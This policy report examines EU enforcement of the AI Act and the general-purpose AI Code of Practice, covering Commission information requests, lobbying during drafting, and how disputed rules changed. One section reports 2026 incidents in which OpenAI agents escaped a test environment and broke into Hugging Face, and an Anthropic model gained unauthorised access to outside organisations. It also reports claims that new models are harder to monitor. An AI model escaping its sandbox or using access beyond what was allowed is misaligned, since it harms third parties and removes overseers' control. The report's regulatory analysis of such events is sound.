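Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

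The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted those that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored its informal questions. If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send another, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the exemption for testing

The Commission's first hard case arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent both companies formal requests. dpa-AFX's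 *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October, but it is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

Both companies had signed the whole Code but still received formal questions, and the Commission was not satisfied with what they offered voluntarily. The Commission keeps the recipients' names confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether companies that refused to sign receive more requests, as it warned.

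It is also disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents.

There are at least two replies. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything that happened during development were exempt. Second, the exemption applies only until a company places the model on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models involved was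 the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, the exemption would be much harder to invoke. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this is of limited help to the Commission. The phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and the OpenAI agents had escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated. The argument from Article 55 seems stronger, although no court has yet ruled on it. If the exemption does apply, the AI Act, on which the Code is based, does not cover some of the most dangerous points in a model's development.

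In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines and no restrictions on any model.

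### Slow enforcement and companies' own statements

The Commission has faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, campaign organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's heads of government. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests by using the rest of its powers, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests.

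The Commission rejects the suggestion that the law is not being enforced. Cornelißen reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September, "The AI Act is fully enforced." Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Virkkunen pointed to the information requests in October as evidence that enforcement had begun.

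The timing partly supports both sides. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, which is quick for a new regulator. But about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred.

The complaint about self-reporting is harder to answer. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, but it responded by asking the same companies for more information. The AI Office or independent experts would have to evaluate the models directly to get evidence the companies had not selected.

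The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure. It also adds to the Office's work. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, as well as those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

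## Did industry weaken the Code?

Regulatory capture means steering rules or a regulator towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public purpose. Lobbying alone does not prove capture, because a company that persuades the drafters to drop a test that would not have worked saves money but may also improve the rule. The charge against the Code therefore depends on whether companies had better access to the drafters than everyone else, and whether the drafters weakened the text as a result.

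There is strong evidence that access was unequal, but mixed evidence that industry weakened the text. Rules on discrimination and copyright became weaker, and the drafters did not record why. The drafters also weakened the rule on outside evaluation after companies objected, but later restored much of its strength. The clearest documented concession gave companies more time to report to the AI Office.

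### Why companies had leverage

AI companies have trained the models and run most of the tests, so drafters depend on them to learn what is feasible. The largest companies can also pay staff to follow every meeting and answer every questionnaire. Because signing is voluntary, companies can threaten not to sign. In December 2024, CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, warned in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that "developer adherence to the Code is seriously at risk without major improvements".

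Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some people in the EU strengthened the companies' threat not to sign by treating Big Tech signatures as the measure of the Code's success. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could adopt the Code without those signatures. In July 2026, the Commission lost the power to give a code general validity, so the threat may be more effective when the AI Office next revises the Code.

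The same dependence on companies is also an argument for the method, because officials working alone would probably have written worse rules on subjects such as testing a model for biological risks. The method was also fast. The chairs finished the Code a little over nine months after the first plenary, whereas the first standard for high-risk AI systems took more than three years. The AI Office can also update a code without asking Parliament and Council for a new law, which matters when models change every few months.

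### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published the most detailed account of the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access*, in April 2025, before the final text appeared. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

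By the two groups' count, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Just over 30 model providers were reportedly invited to separate workshops with the chairs, and 15 of those were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. The remaining 350 or so organisations could attend only the large online meetings. They could not write in a chat there, and the AI Office usually considered the ten written questions with the most votes. Sources told the two groups that the AI Office never circulated the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

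Small organisations had other difficulties. Deadlines to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she copied names off the screen to find possible allies. Her organisation complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure", and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

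Companies also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did by head count, but a workshop with the drafters gives more influence than one of a thousand seats in an online meeting. CCIA Europe objected that participants had only ten days to review the first draft. That was a fair complaint, though the short deadline hurt small organisations more than CCIA Europe's own members.

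The two groups also questioned the AI Office's decision to hire the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and CEPS counts Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

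Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Nobody has shown that the contractors changed a provision, though a summary can easily leave out a point. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. The AI Office had required the chairs to have no financial stake in the outcome, and there is no obvious reason for it to be less strict with the people who summarised comments for them.

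Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the Code was published, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. Their opinion article gives no names or dates for the meetings, but it fits other reports that the drafters consulted providers after the third draft, when the public had no new version to read.

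The US government also intervened. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that called the Code excessively burdensome and, according to press reports, pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a letter against the Code.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied the charge of privileged access, telling Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements of provider-only workshops. The Commission could have argued more convincingly that drafters need to talk to the companies that must carry out the measures. That justifies separate workshops, but it does not explain the missing minutes or the late meeting with civil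 society.

The chairs stressed their independence and the breadth of the consultation. They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. In the second draft, they said they had looked for compromises between providers, civil society and others.

### What happened to three disputed rules

The table shows how the wording changed across Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final Code, whose safety chapter is *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The third draft's wording on discrimination and datasets comes from quotations by Corporate Europe Observatory.

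| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation before release** | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similar to one treated as safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
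| **Large-scale illegal discrimination** | Every company must assess it | Every company must assess it | "other types of risk for potential consideration" | One of the examples companies "draw upon" to identify further risks |
| **Copyright in datasets from third parties** | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No measure |

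The first draft asked for independent testing but left open when it would be appropriate. The second draft narrowed the requirement considerably. The chairs explained that providers had told them that there were few qualified evaluators, that strict rules could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs said they revised the text to address these concerns, so companies' influence on this draft is documented.

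Google wanted further changes. In February 2025 it sent the German finance ministry a paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which argues that mandatory third-party assessments contradict the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. The German lobby register lists the paper under Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

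The next draft reversed this and made outside assessment the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves, although it considered the safeguards as a whole "considerably diluted" since the first draft. According to interface (2025), which favoured mandatory assessment, the question was still "fiercely contested".

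The final Code kept the default and requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company. It asks them to evaluate the model, whereas the third draft had asked for outside assessments of systemic risk more broadly. The exemption for similar models also has a gap, because a company may compare its new model with one released before the Code existed, which outsiders may never have evaluated. But this gap does not help a company whose new model is much more capable than the old one, and such models most need outside evaluation.

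The companies' fear of pre-approval had a more lasting effect on deadlines. Under the first draft, companies would have sent the AI Office their safety reports before deciding to release a model. In the second, the chairs wrote that the report was due at the time of release "but not before", and described this as one of their responses to the providers' concerns. The final Code kept that timing and allows some companies extra time after release.

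**Fundamental rights.** The first draft already divided risks into a mandatory list and a weaker one, though critics often blame the second draft for this. Under the first draft, companies "may identify" further risks such as mass surveillance. The second was slightly firmer, since companies would "commit to considering" them. Both drafts put large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list.

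The third draft removed it. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording, according to lobby papers Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, and the timing suggests that they succeeded, but neither proves that the chairs acted on their request.

The change also has a legal explanation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. This can be read to exclude discrimination against job applicants, because much weaker models can discriminate too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks this reading is too narrow. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that recital 110 of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. The AI Office may also have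 contributed to the change. In a note in the second draft, it said that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines because the list had to apply to all providers, including those that did not sign the Code.

The final Code restored a little of what the third draft had removed. It lists risks to fundamental rights as one of five types of risk and directs companies to draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. Each company still decides whether such a risk is systemic for its model. This outcome shows a possible reason why the three EU institutions had once excluded fundamental rights from co-regulation.

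**Copyright.** Corporate Europe Observatory says that the third draft replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with mere "reasonable efforts". This overstates the change, because the first draft already limited due diligence to what was "reasonable", and the second used the phrase "reasonable and proportionate efforts". When Google asked for "reasonable efforts" in its February paper, it was partly requesting wording that was already in the second draft.

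The study also says that a ban on infringing uses of a model became a promise to "mitigate the risks" of infringing output, but these are different measures. Under the second draft, companies would prohibit infringing uses in their terms and, separately, make "best efforts" to stop models from memorising protected works. The final Code has both a prohibition and a requirement for technical safeguards. ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI* describes the third draft more moderately, as keeping the earlier principles in "a less incisive tone".

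The larger loss came after the study, when the measure on third-party datasets was dropped from the copyright chapter. This happened between March and July 2025, when the chairs published no drafts, and the reason is not on record. The final chapter's rules on lawful access and piracy sites apply to crawling the web, so they do not cover protected works that a company obtains as a ready-made collection. Open Future, a group that works on copyright and open access, had already warned that the third draft would leave the downloading of pirated books outside the Code.

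The second draft proposed performance indicators, such as the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. Google argued that these would create perverse incentives, and the third draft replaced them with what the chairs called sharper reporting commitments. The first draft asked companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed. The final Code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where needed to manage systemic risk. Google had called the transparency requirements excessive.

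The Commission has since used a similar process for a code on marking AI-generated content, and the second draft of that code was also softer than the first. Industry pressure could explain the softening of both codes, but it could also be that drafters start with a demanding text because they expect to give some of it up.

### The complaint that the Code went too far

Industry also alleged illegitimate influence. CCIA Europe argued that the second draft brought back ideas that legislators had expressly rejected, and warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. CCIA Europe's two main examples were mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for small and large developers.

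The second example is weak because Recital 109 of the Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, and the drafts quote it. The first is stronger. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it, so the chairs had to rely on their interpretation of a recital, which can help to interpret a duty but is a weak basis for creating one.

The chairs' best answer is that a company that objects to outside evaluators need not sign the Code. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, anticipated this answer, arguing that a Code stricter than the Act would leave signatories worse off than companies that refused. That is a problem for a voluntary scheme, although signatories get easier supervision in return.

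The same article objected to requirements during development, arguing that many models never reach the market, and to the breadth of "harmful manipulation" as a risk. The final Code kept both, though they would have been obvious things to remove if industry had controlled the drafting. The objection to rules on development also looks weaker after the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

CCIA's article argues that the Code should be measured against the Act, and that comparing one draft with another proves little. Critics of industry should accept this point too. The first draft was only a proposal, so a company that persuades the drafters to require less has not necessarily weakened the law.

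### What lawmakers and companies made of the result

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act took the opposite view from CCIA of what legislators intended. In March 2025 a group of them wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that the group included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the law. Fortune (2025) linked their worries to lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

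Authors' organisations were also dissatisfied. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Nina George, its honorary president, wanted companies to disclose every protected work they had used, because authors who do not know whether a model was trained on their books cannot complain or check that a company respected their refusal to allow it. The Code does not require such a list.

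Companies' decisions about signing the final text are mixed evidence on whether industry weakened it. Google signed the whole Code after months of objections, either because the drafters had addressed enough of its objections or because some of them had been bargaining positions. xAI refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that they still contained commitments it did not want to make.

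A later dispute is about whether the Code requires less than the Act itself, which would be more serious than requiring less than an early draft. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse companies from this in some circumstances. The second draft had asked for detailed figures on energy use and emissions, and Google had objected that such disclosures were disproportionate and a security risk.

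The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and to clarify why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026). She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity. The July amendments made that last question moot, but if the Commission can only accept or reject a code as a whole, it will find it hard to correct a single provision that requires less than the Act.
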